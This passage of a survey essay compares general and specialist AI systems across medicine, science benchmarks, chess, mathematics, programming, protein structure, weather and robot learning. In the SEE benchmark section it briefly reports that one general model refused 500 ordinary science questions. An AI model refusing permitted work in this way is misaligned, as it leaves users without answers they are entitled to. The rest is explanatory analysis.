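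*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025, updated July 2026) measured how often a system's advice could seriously harm a patient. Its 100 cases were based on real requests from physicians to specialists at Stanford, and experts rated 4,249 possible actions for benefit and harm. Clinical tools from OpenEvidence, Doximity, Amboss and Glass Health made potentially severe errors in 2.9 to 5.4 percent of cases, compared with 8.9 to 24.6 percent for general models. Most of these errors were omissions, such as failing to order a critical test.

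Differences in prompting explain some of that gap. When a prompt encouraged complete recommendations, general models did better and clinical tools did worse, probably because the clinical tools already had similar instructions built in. But the clinical tools stayed ahead of the four best general models under every prompt that Wu and colleagues tried. To check for contamination, the researchers also trained two models on the cases they had made public. Those models did almost perfectly on the public cases but not on the private ones. None of the tested systems showed this pattern.

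For some clinical tools, they also compared API results with results from typing the cases in by hand, and the typed results were always worse. The NYU team had to type every question into the clinical tools because the makers offered no API, so its study may have slightly underestimated the tools' performance. The evidence for this is weak, since the two kinds of testing took place in different months and the tools may have improved in between.

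Gemini 3.1 Pro beat OpenEvidence in the NYU study and lost to it in the study by Feng and colleagues. Because both tested the same general model, a newer one can't explain the reversal, although OpenEvidence may have changed in the meantime. The choice of questions seems a better explanation. Oermann says that NYU physicians tended to ask GPT short questions, while OpenEvidence users asked much longer ones. Each study took its questions from people who had already chosen one kind of tool, and that kind of tool won. Rodman uses OpenEvidence to look up drug doses and a general model for difficult cases.

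None of the three studies measured whether patients did better. Gilles Frydman, who founded one of the first online patient communities, told Spichak that the NYU study therefore has nothing to do with real care. Ghassemi thinks there isn't enough evidence that any of these systems improves outcomes. Rodman replies that nobody expects this of a reference work. Clinicians may also ignore good answers. In a randomized trial of 101 physicians, Wu and colleagues found that access to GPT-5.4 improved treatment plans, but the physicians left out many of its good suggestions and still scored below leading models working alone. In a Kenyan study that Kucharski describes, clinicians ignored just over 60 percent of an AI tool's suggested edits to their notes, and were more likely to adopt its harmful recommendations than its beneficial ones.

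Oermann and Nadler both favor large studies that compare patients whose doctors or hospitals use different tools. Until someone runs such studies, doctors will mostly choose tools for other reasons, such as clear references and a convenient layout. Nadler doubts that benchmarks matter much to doctors. The tool most doctors end up using may therefore be neither the most accurate nor the best for patients.

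### Intern-S1-Pro and the biology specialist

The science comparisons are easier to interpret in one respect, because their questions have fixed answers. *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) describes a general model from Shanghai AI Laboratory that has one trillion parameters and uses 22 billion of them for each token. Its developers trained it on the same biological data as Biology-Instruction, a specialist that works with DNA, RNA and protein sequences, along with much other material. When they compared the two on a protein fluorescence task, Intern-S1-Pro scored 78.14 and the specialist scored 2.57.

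That is by far the largest gap among the tasks. Across all 21, Intern-S1-Pro averages 52.45 and the specialist 39.24. Without the fluorescence task, the averages are 51.2 and 41.1. The median difference is 7.3 points. The specialist wins four tasks, including one on classifying RNA that doesn't code for proteins, by 63.09 to 34.50. The specialist's score of 2.57 on fluorescence may mean its training failed there, so the average and the median are better guides to the value of a larger, broader model.

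Even the average does not isolate the effect of breadth. Intern-S1-Pro is also the larger model, and its developers credit both its size and its stronger general reasoning. They also rewrote the biological data as more fluent text, so the two models' versions of that data shared only the underlying information. To separate these factors, someone would have to train a trillion-parameter model on biology alone, or shrink the generalist to the specialist's size.

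The developers worried about interference too. They write that directly mixing scientific and general data can confuse a model's reasoning. To prevent this, they turned database tables into ordinary sentences and put different instructions before scientific and general training examples, which helps the network distinguish the two. The result is still a single model, but the developers had to build in some separation to combine the two kinds of data.

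The most informative scores may be those of general models that lacked the specialist's training data. On the same biology benchmark, GPT-5.2 scored 10.2 and Gemini 3 Pro 12.0, far below the specialist's 39.24. General ability helped little here without the right training data, but quite a lot with it. A hospital with private records can have the same advantage as the specialist. In *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals*, a network with 0.1 billion parameters, fine-tuned on one hospital's patient requests, sorted them better than a general and a medical language model that were many times larger. The researchers call the comparison asymmetric because only the small network had trained on the hospital's data.

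### Science models on the SEE benchmark

In *Science Edge Evaluation* (SEE), Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 models on 1,116 questions about experimental evidence, such as spectra and microscope images. The 24 general models averaged 37.3 percent and the four science models 25.0 percent. The best model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, reached 54.9 percent.

All four science models belong to the Intern family, so they are closer to one case than to four. One of them, Intern-S1-Pro, made 934 errors and scored 16.3 percent, the lowest score of all 28. It loses to GPT-6 Astra, next to which it is a specialist, but in the biology comparison it is the generalist and beats a model that reads only biological sequences.

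Size can't explain Intern-S1-Pro's poor result, because a 35-billion-parameter relative scored about 22 percent. The age of the models matters more. Judging by its error count, the newer Intern-S2 scored about 33 percent, within 5 points of the general average. Six of the general models also ran at their maximum reasoning setting, while at least three of the science models ran at their default. But Claude Opus 5.5 refused 500 questions, which all counted as wrong, so the general average is somewhat too low. Retrieval played no part, because no model could search in the main test. Han and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison doesn't separate specialization from scale, training or settings.

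The errors hint that science training may have done some harm. In three of the four science models, about 40 percent of classified errors came from relying on familiar scientific knowledge instead of what the image showed, compared with a median of 21.5 percent across all 28 models. A model trained on a lot of text about a protein may answer from that knowledge even when the image shows something unusual. But the rate was only 24.3 percent for the largest Intern-S2 preview, so science training does not inevitably lead to such a high rate.

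### Comparisons that keep the same base model

None of these comparisons holds the base model fixed, and neither does *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, which found that most medical models did no better than several general ones. It cautions that this doesn't show medical fine-tuning to be ineffective, because the models also differ in generation and training scale.

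Several smaller studies avoid the problem by comparing a general model with a medical version of the same model. *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) tests Google's 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 against MedGemma, which Google adapted from it for medicine. With the same prompts and settings, MedGemma answered 53.3 percent of 1,273 MedQA questions correctly, 6.8 percentage points more than Gemma 3. Neither model improved significantly when given passages from a collection of exam explanations.

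Outside text mattered more in *MedMeta* (2026), which asked models to write the conclusion of a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier ones. AI judges rated MedGemma's conclusions above Gemma's when the models worked from memory, but neither experts nor AI judges found a significant difference when the models received source material. This is probably because medical training mainly helps a model remember and organize facts, which helps less when the prompt already contains the relevant ones. The exam explanations may have failed to help because they often didn't contain what the question required.

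Medical fine-tuning does not always help, even when a model answers from memory. *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (2025) finds that it generally improves accuracy on medical tasks. But in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026), UltraMedical, a medical version of the general model Llama 3.1 8B, understood medical jargon less well than the original and was more overconfident about it. By examining the network's components, the researchers found that fine-tuning had left the model's knowledge largely in place but gave too much weight to certain components that respond to jargon.

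A model can also specialize without losing much breadth. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* reports that MedGemma scored only slightly lower than Gemma 3 models of the same size on general tests, and beat much larger general models on medical images. MedGemma is still fairly broad, so its success doesn't show that a narrow model would do equally well.

These gains are modest compared with the differences between base models. In *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (2026), further training on medical text improved Mistral 7B by an average of 6.61 percent on German medical tests. Qwen2.5 7B, a general model of about the same size, scored 9.34 percent higher than Mistral had before that training. A company that adapts an older model to medicine can therefore end up behind a newer general model that has had no medical training, and may have to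 repeat the work on the newer model to get ahead again.

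## Chess, mathematics and protein structure: where special-purpose systems were kept or dropped

The strongest systems in chess, weather forecasting and protein structure prediction are special-purpose systems that were not trained on text. In olympiad mathematics and contest programming, engineers built elaborate special-purpose methods in 2024, but within about a year general models did better without them.

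### From AlphaGo to MuZero

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, relied heavily on knowledge of Go. Its developers first trained a network to imitate human experts' moves, then improved it by having it play against itself. Over the next three years they removed most of what was specific to Go. AlphaGo Zero (2017) learned from self-play alone, starting with random moves. AlphaZero, which followed within two months, applied almost the same procedure to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

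AlphaZero's network takes in a position s and outputs a probability P(s, a) for each legal move a, along with an estimate of who will win. Before each move, the program explores possible continuations, repeatedly following the move with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c × P(s, a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the average result the search has found after move a, N(s, a) is how often it has tried that move, N(s) is how often it has visited the position, and c is a constant. At first the second term dominates, so the search follows the network's suggestions, but Q dominates as visits add up. The search usually finds better moves than the network alone would choose, so the training program adjusts the network toward the search's choices and the actual results of the games. This improves the network, which in turn improves the next search.

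AlphaZero's search still needs the rules of the game to work out which position follows each move. MuZero (2019) replaced them with a learned model. One part of its network turns the current position into an internal state, another predicts the next state and any reward after a given move, and a third outputs move probabilities and the expected result. DeepMind still supplied the legal moves in the current position, but MuZero looked ahead using only its own predictions. It roughly matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, did slightly better at Go, and also learned to play 57 Atari games.

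DeepMind nevertheless trained a new network for every board game and every Atari game in these main results. Sharing one network across games would probably have helped little. In translation, a shared network helped most with languages that had little text, but a program that plays against itself can generate as many games as its developers have the computing power to run. A general learning method is therefore mixed evidence for the outsourcing scenario. It makes a narrow module easier to produce, because nobody has to design the next one from scratch.

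### Chess engines against language models

The engineers of Stockfish, one of the best chess engines, replaced its hand-written rules for judging positions with a neural network but kept the rest of the specialist system, including its older style of search. ChessBase's *Hassabis on chess and AI* (2026) therefore goes a little too far in describing AlphaZero as the program on which all modern chess engines are based.

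Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, rated engines and general models on one Elo scale. A player rated d points above an opponent should score 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) points per game, with a draw worth half a point, so a 400-point rating lead means a score of about 0.91 per game. The ratings below match the scale of the chess site Lichess. The rating for the network of Leela, an open-source engine, playing without search comes from Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026), which reports on the same research.

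| Player | Rating |
|---|---|
| Leela's network, no search | 2987 |
| Median human grandmaster | 2730 |
| Queen (Leela's network joined to a small language model) | 2697 |
| Stockfish, 1,000 positions per move | 2597 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 |
| Stockfish, 100 positions per move | 2085 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2071 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1822 |

Against Leela's network, Gemini 3.1 Pro should score about one point in a hundred games. GPT-5.6 Sol is about as strong as Stockfish limited to examining 100 positions, which takes an ordinary computer a tiny fraction of a second. Each language model played only 32 games, so its rating is approximate, but the gap is far too large for that to matter.

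General models have improved quickly, though. *LLM CHESS* (2025) reported that only one of the language models it rated, OpenAI's o3, was better than the average chess.com player, who is rated 611. The two sites' scales differ, but a rise to around 2,000 in under a year is very large. If the rise continued, general models could catch up with engines in playing strength.

Language models would have much more trouble catching up with Leela in computational efficiency. Leela's network has 240 million parameters and applies them to 64 squares, which takes about 15 billion multiplications per position. A language model that used 100 billion parameters per token and wrote 10,000 tokens before each move (both figures are invented, but plausible) would need about 65,000 times as many. Someone who only wants good chess moves has no reason to use that much computation.

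Chess skill also varies widely among models that are all good at general work. In *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), leading models from early 2026 played 40 games against each rival. The models saw the position and past moves as text, had no tools and no list of legal moves, and lost if they gave four illegal answers in a row. On the project's own scale, which starts at 0 for the weakest model, Gemini 3 Pro rated 1325 and Claude Opus 4.5 rated 236. OpenAI's o3 rated 1009, ahead of its successor GPT-5.2 at 933. These differences probably come from what each company included in training.

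Queen is the closest example here to Bostrom's upload that hires a module. Bhaskar and colleagues froze Leela's network and a general language model with 3 billion parameters, and trained only new connecting layers and a few new tokens for pieces and squares. These layers let the language model read Leela's internal numbers as it writes. The team first trained the connection on questions about the board, such as which pieces attack a given square, then taught the language model to explain moves using examples by GPT-5.6 Sol. Seven rounds of self-improvement followed. In each round, the model analyzed the positions after its three most promising moves, a second language model merged those analyses into one explanation, and the team trained Queen on the result unless Stockfish showed that its moves were worse. Queen's rating rose from 1782 to 2697.

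Novaknown's headline figure, a rating of 514 without the Leela engine, comes from an early version of Queen that the researchers trained with a written list of the pieces instead. They did not remove Leela from the finished Queen. The early version without Leela lost all 32 games, so 514 is just the bottom of the scale. The early version with Leela had a rating of 1782.

In another test from the same set, the researchers kept Leela but skipped the questions about the board, and the result also rated 514. Leela is an excellent chess module, but it did not help the language model until the two were fitted together. This supports Bostrom's thought that modules may need tailoring, although here only a thin connecting layer was tailored and both parts stayed unchanged. The combined system, Queen, is also 290 points weaker than Leela's network and should score only about 16 percent against it.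 Queen's advantage is that it can explain its moves, though an AI judge found that GPT-5.6 Sol used chess concepts more accurately.

### Olympiad mathematics and the theorems of 2026

Google DeepMind used two specialist systems on the six problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AlphaProof worked in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. It applied AlphaZero's method by treating proof as a game. The position was the list of statements still to be proved, a move was a proof step, and Lean computed what remained after each move. DeepMind had fine-tuned a Gemini model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean so that AlphaProof had enough to practice on. AlphaGeometry 2 combined a language model, which proposed extra points and lines for a diagram, with a program that derived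 their consequences.

AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, scoring 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. People had to translate the problems into Lean, and some solutions took up to three days, while students get nine hours over two days. The systems solved neither of the two combinatorics problems.

A year later, DeepMind entered an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, a general language model that explores several lines of reasoning in parallel before it answers. It read the problems in ordinary language and finished within the students' time limit, and the olympiad's graders marked its proofs. It solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points, enough for gold. DeepMind had given it extra reinforcement learning on mathematical reasoning, a collection of good solutions and some general advice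 about olympiad problems. Gemini still got specialist training, but it did not need Lean or a separate geometry program.

The 2025 result shows that Deep Think, a general model that could also write code or answer a letter, could reach the same standard as formal systems without writing formal proofs. It doesn't show that formal systems had become worse. The problems were different, and Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, also solved five of the six that year. Aristotle writes its proofs in Lean, so nobody needs to read them to know that they are correct.

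By 2026, AI was proving research theorems. The Jacobian conjecture held that if a polynomial map has a constant nonzero Jacobian determinant, which measures how the map stretches volume, then another polynomial map can undo it. Someone using Fable, a general language model from Anthropic, found a counterexample in three dimensions. Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, notes that it is very quick to check and that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it. This is the clearest case of a generalist model contributing to research mathematics, because people also use Fable for everyday work.

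The other two involve models that Anthropic has not released. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted two standard assumptions about how fast computers can solve certain problems. One was that finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero takes time roughly proportional to the square of the list's length. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened. Anthropic's public models are all general-purpose, so this one probably is too, but it may have had extra training in mathematics.

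The third theorem, the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, limits how much quantum computers can gain on most random inputs. According to *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, 2026), the startup Physical Superintelligence proved it with its own research system, running a non-public Anthropic model. The model was probably general, but the system around it was built for research. The proof also has a certificate from Lean, which was part of the special machinery that Deep Think did without in 2025. Here Lean had the narrower job of checking the proof.

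### Contest programming: o1-ioi and o3

Programming offers a closer comparison, because one company built both systems and tested them on the same problems. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) describes o1-ioi, a specialist built for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. OpenAI started from its general reasoning model o1 and continued reinforcement learning with an emphasis on hard programming problems. Engineers then added a strategy for the contest.

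The strategy worked around a limit of 50 submissions per problem. Each olympiad problem consists of subtasks that earn points separately, so the engineers had o1-ioi write 10,000 programs for each subtask. The model also wrote test inputs. The system grouped programs that gave the same outputs on all of these inputs, on the theory that they were probably the same solution. A formula ranked the groups using a learned score and the results on public tests. The system then submitted the best programs, starting with the hardest subtasks.

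In the live contest, with the same ten hours as human contestants, o1-ioi scored 213 of 600 points, about the middle of the field. Submitting 50 programs chosen at random would have earned 156 points on average, so the selection strategy added 57.

OpenAI later gave the same six problems to o3, a general model with no contest strategy of this kind, and kept the limit of 50 submissions. For each problem, OpenAI drew 1,024 answers from the full problem statement and submitted the 50 on which o3 had spent the most computation. The model scored 395.64, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. The engineers also noticed that o3 had learned to do some of the checking itself. For hard problems, it often wrote a second program that was simple but slow, and compared its answers with those of the fast one.

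| System | Olympiad score (50 submissions) | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | – | 1673 |
| o1-ioi, extra coding training only | – | 1807 |
| o1-ioi, with full contest strategy | 213 | 2214 |
| o3 | 395.64 | 2724 |

The last column gives ratings from simulated contests on Codeforces, a programming contest website. OpenAI used an earlier version of o3 for these tests. Specializing o1 raised its rating by 541 points, and three quarters of the gain came from the contest strategy. The next general model, o3, scored 510 points higher than the specialized o1. Similarly, in medicine, a newer base model could outweigh the benefit of medical training.

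The comparison doesn't show that the strategy would have been useless for o3, because OpenAI's paper reports no test of o3 using it. o3 was also tested on the olympiad problems after the contest, although the company says the problems came out after the model's training data ended. o3 also had much more training than o1. A company that could afford only o1 would have been right to build the specialist.

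### What AlphaFold and the hurricane model take in

Proteins are chains of amino acids, and each chain folds into a shape that largely determines what it does. AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind presented in 2020, takes in the chain as a sequence of letters, one for each amino acid, along with similar sequences from other species and, where they exist, the known shapes of related proteins. It outputs the position of every atom except hydrogen, and a confidence score for each amino acid. For a chain of 300 amino acids, it predicts the positions of roughly 2,400 atoms, or 7,200 coordinates.

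The sequences from other species help because parts of a protein that touch tend to change together over evolution. If a mutation replaces one amino acid with a larger one, the amino acid it touches may later be replaced by a smaller one. When two distant positions in the chain vary together across thousands of species, they are probably neighbors in the folded shape. AlphaFold learned to combine such clues by training on the public archive of laboratory-measured protein structures.

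Little of this information exists as prose. Reading in a paper that a protein carries oxygen or is associated with a disease hardly narrows down where 2,400 atoms are. The exact positions are in the archive, and AlphaFold trains on them directly. AlphaFold did benefit from covering more kinds of molecules. AlphaFold 3 (2024) also handles DNA, RNA and small molecules, and it beat dedicated programs at predicting how drug-like molecules attach to proteins. One network can learn these tasks together, presumably because they share chemistry with protein folding.

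Google DeepMind's hurricane model, WeatherNext Cyclones, is equally remote from language. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) lists all of the model's inputs. The main one is the state of the atmosphere at two moments six hours apart, on a global grid with squares about 28 kilometers across. At each of the grid's roughly one million points, this includes temperature, humidity, wind and related quantities at 13 levels, and five surface measurements, such as sea temperature, for a total of 83 numbers. The model also gets a map of land and sea, the height of the ground, and the time of day and year.

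It outputs the same quantities for six hours later, along with rainfall and the position, strength and size of any tropical cyclone. The program then feeds the predicted weather back in, and 60 steps make a 15-day forecast. Each run includes 32 random numbers that vary the forecast, so forecasters can produce 1,000 versions and see how often a storm reaches a given city. Hugging Face's *WeatherNext Cyclones*, a guide to a public copy of the model, lists 183.8 million parameters, fewer than Leela's network has.

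The model replaces two kinds of specialist. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) explains that forecasters had used coarse global models to predict a storm's path and detailed local ones to predict its strength. The new model predicts both, and its three-day forecasts are on average as good as the earlier two-day ones. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports that by September it had predicted that year's storm paths more accurately than every other public model and the National Hurricane Center's official forecasts. Meszaros (2026), in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, describes a single case from October, weak evidence on its own, in which the model correctly put Hurricane Isaias on course for the Florida Panhandle while conventional models pointed to Louisiana.

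Nobody seems to have tested whether adding text to the training data would improve this model. It probably wouldn't, because news reports and textbooks mostly repeat, less exactly, what the measurements already contain. Alet and colleagues did test the effect of adding a closely related task, by comparing a network trained only on global weather with one trained on both weather and cyclone records. Adding the cyclone records left forecasts of ordinary weather almost unchanged and slightly improved forecasts of storm paths five to seven days ahead. If cyclone records add so little to weather forecasting, text on unrelated subjects is unlikely to add more.

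A modular design can do about as well as Google's model on at least one measure. ECMWF's *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* describes a small network that corrects wind speeds in the European weather center's existing global AI forecast. The correction cut errors in storm strength to about a third. The remaining error in maximum wind speed, around 11 knots, was statistically indistinguishable from that of Google's model. The center can also improve the correction and the global model separately, which is the usual advantage of a module.

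General assistants are still useful in weather forecasting, since most people don't want 83 numbers at a million points. According to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext 3*, Google's newest weather model supplies forecasts to Search, Maps and the Gemini assistant. In Gemini, the language model answers the user with forecasts from the specialist model.

### Three conditions and a misfit

These five fields suggest three possible reasons why a specialist survives. The knowledge it needs may not be in text. The specialist may have a simulator, an exact checker or a large store of measurements to learn from. Or its task may always have the same kinds of input and output.

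| Field | Knowledge mostly in text | Simulator, checker or measurements | Fixed inputs and outputs | Special machinery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | no | yes | yes | kept |
| Protein structure | no | yes | yes | kept |
| Hurricanes | no | yes | yes | kept |
| Olympiad mathematics | yes | yes | no | mostly dropped |
| Contest programming | yes | yes | no | dropped |

All five fields have simulators, exact data or some equivalent. Lean can check a proof, and test cases can check a program. Good feedback of this sort helps engineers train a specialist, but it also lets them train a general model by reinforcement learning. It may explain why AI became so good in all five fields, but it doesn't explain why some kept special-purpose systems and others dropped them.

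Chess is easy to write down, and there are libraries of books about it, yet chess engines remain far ahead of general-purpose models. How well a generalist does seems to depend on whether text contains most of what a player needs to know. A grandmaster's written comments leave out nearly all of the pattern recognition behind a move, while a written proof contains the whole argument. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) use chess as an example and argue that protein folding and laundry folding need different AIs. Their case is stronger in fields like chess than in mathematics.

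In these five fields, the language condition and the fixed-task condition always predict the same outcome, so the table can't show which one matters. Translation can, because there the two conditions predict different outcomes. The knowledge needed for translation is almost entirely in text, which suggests that general models should win. But the task has stayed much the same for decades, which suggests that specialists should survive.

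Both predictions were partly right. General models usually translate best, but cheap specialist models derived from them, such as Hunyuan-MT, remain in use. The language condition seems to predict where a system's ability comes from, while a fixed task makes it worthwhile to transfer that ability to a smaller model.

Chess and weather are therefore more useful examples for the outsourcing scenario than translation. Unlike Hunyuan-MT, Leela and the hurricane model never needed a generalist, and engineers could keep training their successors even if there were no language models.

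## Vision and robot control: when tasks conflict inside one network

Much of what a robot needs to know, such as how tightly to hold a wet glass, is missing from text. A similar gap favored specialists in chess and weather forecasting, but a household robot's tasks vary too much for anyone to build a specialist for each one. Engineers would like a single network that handles many physical tasks, but they have long worried that the tasks would interfere with each other. Researchers in computer vision had the same worry, because they often want several kinds of information from one image.

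### Conflict in a single training step

Suppose a network with only two parameters is learning tasks A and B. The gradient for A is (1, 0) and the gradient for B is (−1, 1). The simplest training method adds the gradients to get (0, 1), then subtracts a small multiple η of that sum from the parameters. A's loss changes by −η times the dot product of (1, 0) and (0, 1), which is zero. B's loss falls by η, half as much as it would if the network were learning B alone.

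Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, proposed a remedy. They call two gradients conflicting when their dot product is negative. Here it is −1. Their method removes from each gradient the part that works against the other:

g_A′ = g_A − (g_A · g_B / ‖g_B‖²) × g_B

The squared length of g_B, written ‖g_B‖², is 2 in this example, so A's gradient becomes (1, 0) + ½ × (−1, 1) = (0.5, 0.5). This is at right angles to B's gradient, so a small step along it leaves B's loss unchanged. The same operation turns B's gradient into (0, 1), and the network's update is the sum, (0.5, 1.5). A's loss now falls by 0.5η, and B's still falls by η.

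Part of this improvement comes from the new update being about 1.6 times as long as the old one. At equal length, A's loss would fall by 0.32η and B's by 0.63η, for a total of 0.95η, slightly less than the η from plain addition. The total could not be higher than η, because the summed gradient is the direction in which the total loss falls fastest. Gradient surgery mainly spreads the progress more evenly between the tasks.

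Yu and colleagues expect conflict to cause harm when one gradient is also much larger than the other and the loss curves sharply, but not on its own. If B's gradient were (−10, 10), the sum would be (−9, 10), and A's loss would rise by 9η. Sharp curvature makes this worse because a gradient describes the slope only at the starting point, so B's loss can stop falling partway through the step while A's keeps rising. In their experiments with simulated robot tasks, surgery raised performance by more than 30 percentage points.

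### Which vision tasks help each other

Another remedy is to keep conflicting tasks in separate networks. Standley, Zamir and colleagues (2019), in *Which Tasks Should Be Learned Together in Multi-task Learning?*, tested this on about 4 million images from 3D scans of buildings. Their main experiments used five tasks: labeling objects, estimating depth, finding the direction each surface faces (its "normal"), detecting distinctive points, and tracing edges. They trained a network for each of the 31 possible combinations.

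One network trained on all five tasks had a total loss 19 percent higher than five separate networks of the same size, about 4 million parameters each. But the five networks together took five times as much computation to run. When the team shrank them until their total computation matched that of the shared network, the two designs did about equally well.

Using a larger network, with 16.5 million parameters, raised the average effect of training tasks in pairs from −1.2 percent to +13.5 percent, relative to separate half-size networks. The increase resembles the effect of size in translation, but it came mostly from a few pairings that greatly improved edge tracing or point finding, in one case by 89 percent. The median effect was about 1.4 percent at both sizes, and the number of gains rose only from 11 out of 20 to 12. The pairings that worked well in the small network generally weren't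 the ones that worked well in the large one.

Similarity between tasks was also a poor guide to which ones would train well together. Depth and surface normals both describe three-dimensional shape, but training them together in the small network slightly reduced performance on average. Across all the experiments, learning surface normals helped the other task in 15 of 16 pairings, but predictions of the normals usually got worse.

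When the team used only 5 percent of the images, most tasks did worse when trained in pairs than when trained alone. In translation, scarce data made sharing a network more useful, probably because each language pair adds new sentences. These vision tasks all use the same images, so a second task adds only new labels.

Standley and colleagues then searched for the best way to divide the tasks among networks. In the small-network experiment, a well-chosen set of networks did better than five separate ones while using half the computation to run. When the compute budget allowed five full networks, the best set used each network for a single task, but three of the five had been trained on three tasks each. A module used for one task can therefore be trained on several. A firm selling depth estimates, for example, could train its module on other tasks as well and use only the depth output.

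### Adding the losses

Many alternatives to gradient surgery soon followed, most of which calculate a separate gradient for each task. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) compared several of them with simply adding the losses. When adding the losses, it used standard techniques from single-task training, such as penalizing large parameters and stopping before the network overfits.

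None of the special methods consistently did better than addition on vision tasks or on sets of 10 and 50 simulated robot tasks, and they were often much slower. On a data set of faces with 40 labels per image, gradient surgery took about 35 times as long as addition. With 50 robot tasks, a run took more than a week, compared with about 15 hours for addition. Kurin and colleagues think earlier studies underestimated addition partly because they hadn't put the rewards from different robot tasks on a common scale.

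Kurin and colleagues suggest that the special methods work partly by preventing overfitting, which techniques that need less computation can also do. In the face experiment, plain addition without those techniques quickly brought the training loss of every task close to its best possible value, so conflict between the tasks had not stopped the network from fitting all of them. The harder problem was doing well on new images. Kurin and colleagues call this a partial explanation and don't rule out settings where addition does worse.

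These experiments used networks that are tiny by today's standards, and later work has mostly made special methods for handling task conflict look less necessary. *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning Enables Parameter Scaling* (2025) reports that a simple network beat elaborate multi-task designs on simulated robot tasks once it had as many parameters as they did. Training on more tasks also helped large networks keep their ability to learn. *Learning Pareto Stationary Fronts via Single-Pass Backpropagation* (2026) notes that methods for removing conflict can harm performance. Researchers have kept working on better methods, though. With the one in *Fantastic Multi-Task Gradient Updates and How to Find Them In a Cone* (2025), a single shared policy (the network that chooses a robot's actions) reached a success rate of 0.89 on ten robot tasks, compared with 0.90 for ten separate policies.

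Tasks may conflict little in language models. In *PiKE*, Li, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured the cosine similarity between gradients while training one model on six languages and another on six kinds of English text. Cosine similarity runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. It seldom fell below −0.1 between languages and was mostly positive between kinds of English text. Gradient surgery made almost no difference because there was rarely any conflict to correct.

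*MorphAct* (2026) reports that in the vision-language part of one robot policy, gradients from different tasks conflicted in 47.8 percent of comparisons. A training step on one task typically raised the loss on 32 of the 64 others. *MorphAct* interprets this as competing demands, but two unrelated directions in a space with many dimensions would also conflict about half the time. Even batches from the same task conflicted in 38.9 percent of comparisons. The tasks seem to have little in common at this level of detail, but these results don't show that they oppose one another.

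### Gato and Open X-Embodiment

In 2022 DeepMind presented Gato, a network with 1.2 billion parameters that could play Atari games, caption images, chat, and stack blocks with a real robot arm. It reached at least half of an expert's score on more than 450 of 604 control tasks. But it matched or beat the average human score in 23 Atari games, while a version trained only on Atari did so in 44. Gato learned mainly by imitating specialist agents, whereas in translation the specialist Hunyuan-MT learned from general models.

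Open X-Embodiment, a 2023 project, tested whether data from some types of robot could improve the control of others. Researchers from 21 institutions pooled more than a million recordings from 22 types of robot and used them to train RT-1-X, a policy with about 35 million parameters. In laboratories with small data sets, RT-1-X's success rate was on average about 50 percent higher than that of the methods the laboratories had developed for their own robots.

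RT-1-X, which was trained on the pooled data, succeeded in 73 percent of trials on the robot for which Google had a large data set of its own. RT-1, the same kind of network trained only on Google's data, succeeded in 92 percent. The much larger RT-2-X, with 55 billion parameters, also trained on data from other laboratories but reached 91 percent. This fits the finding in translation that interference often comes from a shortage of capacity, although RT-2-X also had the advantage of starting from a vision-language model.

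Breadth also helped robots learn new skills. When Google tested its robot on skills that appeared only in another robot's data, RT-2-X succeeded about three times as often as a similar model trained without that data. For a laboratory with enough recordings of its own tasks, the main reason to share data was therefore to gain new abilities, since sharing barely affected the old ones.

### One shared policy against a bank of policies

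These results are old for robotics, but researchers still compare shared and separate policies. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (November 2026), from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the company Anyverse Dynamics, compared the two on 100 simulated household tasks, such as cooking hot dogs, setting a table and installing a modem. The training data included 200 human demonstrations of each task, about 1,950 hours in all.

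The shared policy used one set of parameters for all 100 tasks. The alternative used several policies, each trained on a subset of the tasks. The team used earlier evaluations to choose a policy and its settings for each task, and fixed these choices before the reported test. Each task had ten test episodes, and an episode counted as a success only if the robot completed the whole task.

| System | Successful episodes | Tasks completed at least once | Average share of goals met |
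|---|---|---|---|
| One shared policy | 27.20% | 70 | 0.460 |
| Bank of policies | 40.60% | 80 | 0.604 |
| Bank plus a general model that corrects mistakes | 45.40% | 88 | 0.641 |

The bank's lead of 13.4 percentage points is large, but the team says it partly reflects the choice of checkpoints (saved versions of a network) and execution settings. Trying several checkpoints on each task and keeping the best would help even if none of them were specialists. The bank also had far more parameters in total, with 25 checkpoints for the first 50 tasks alone, so the comparison doesn't show how a shared policy of the same total size would have done.

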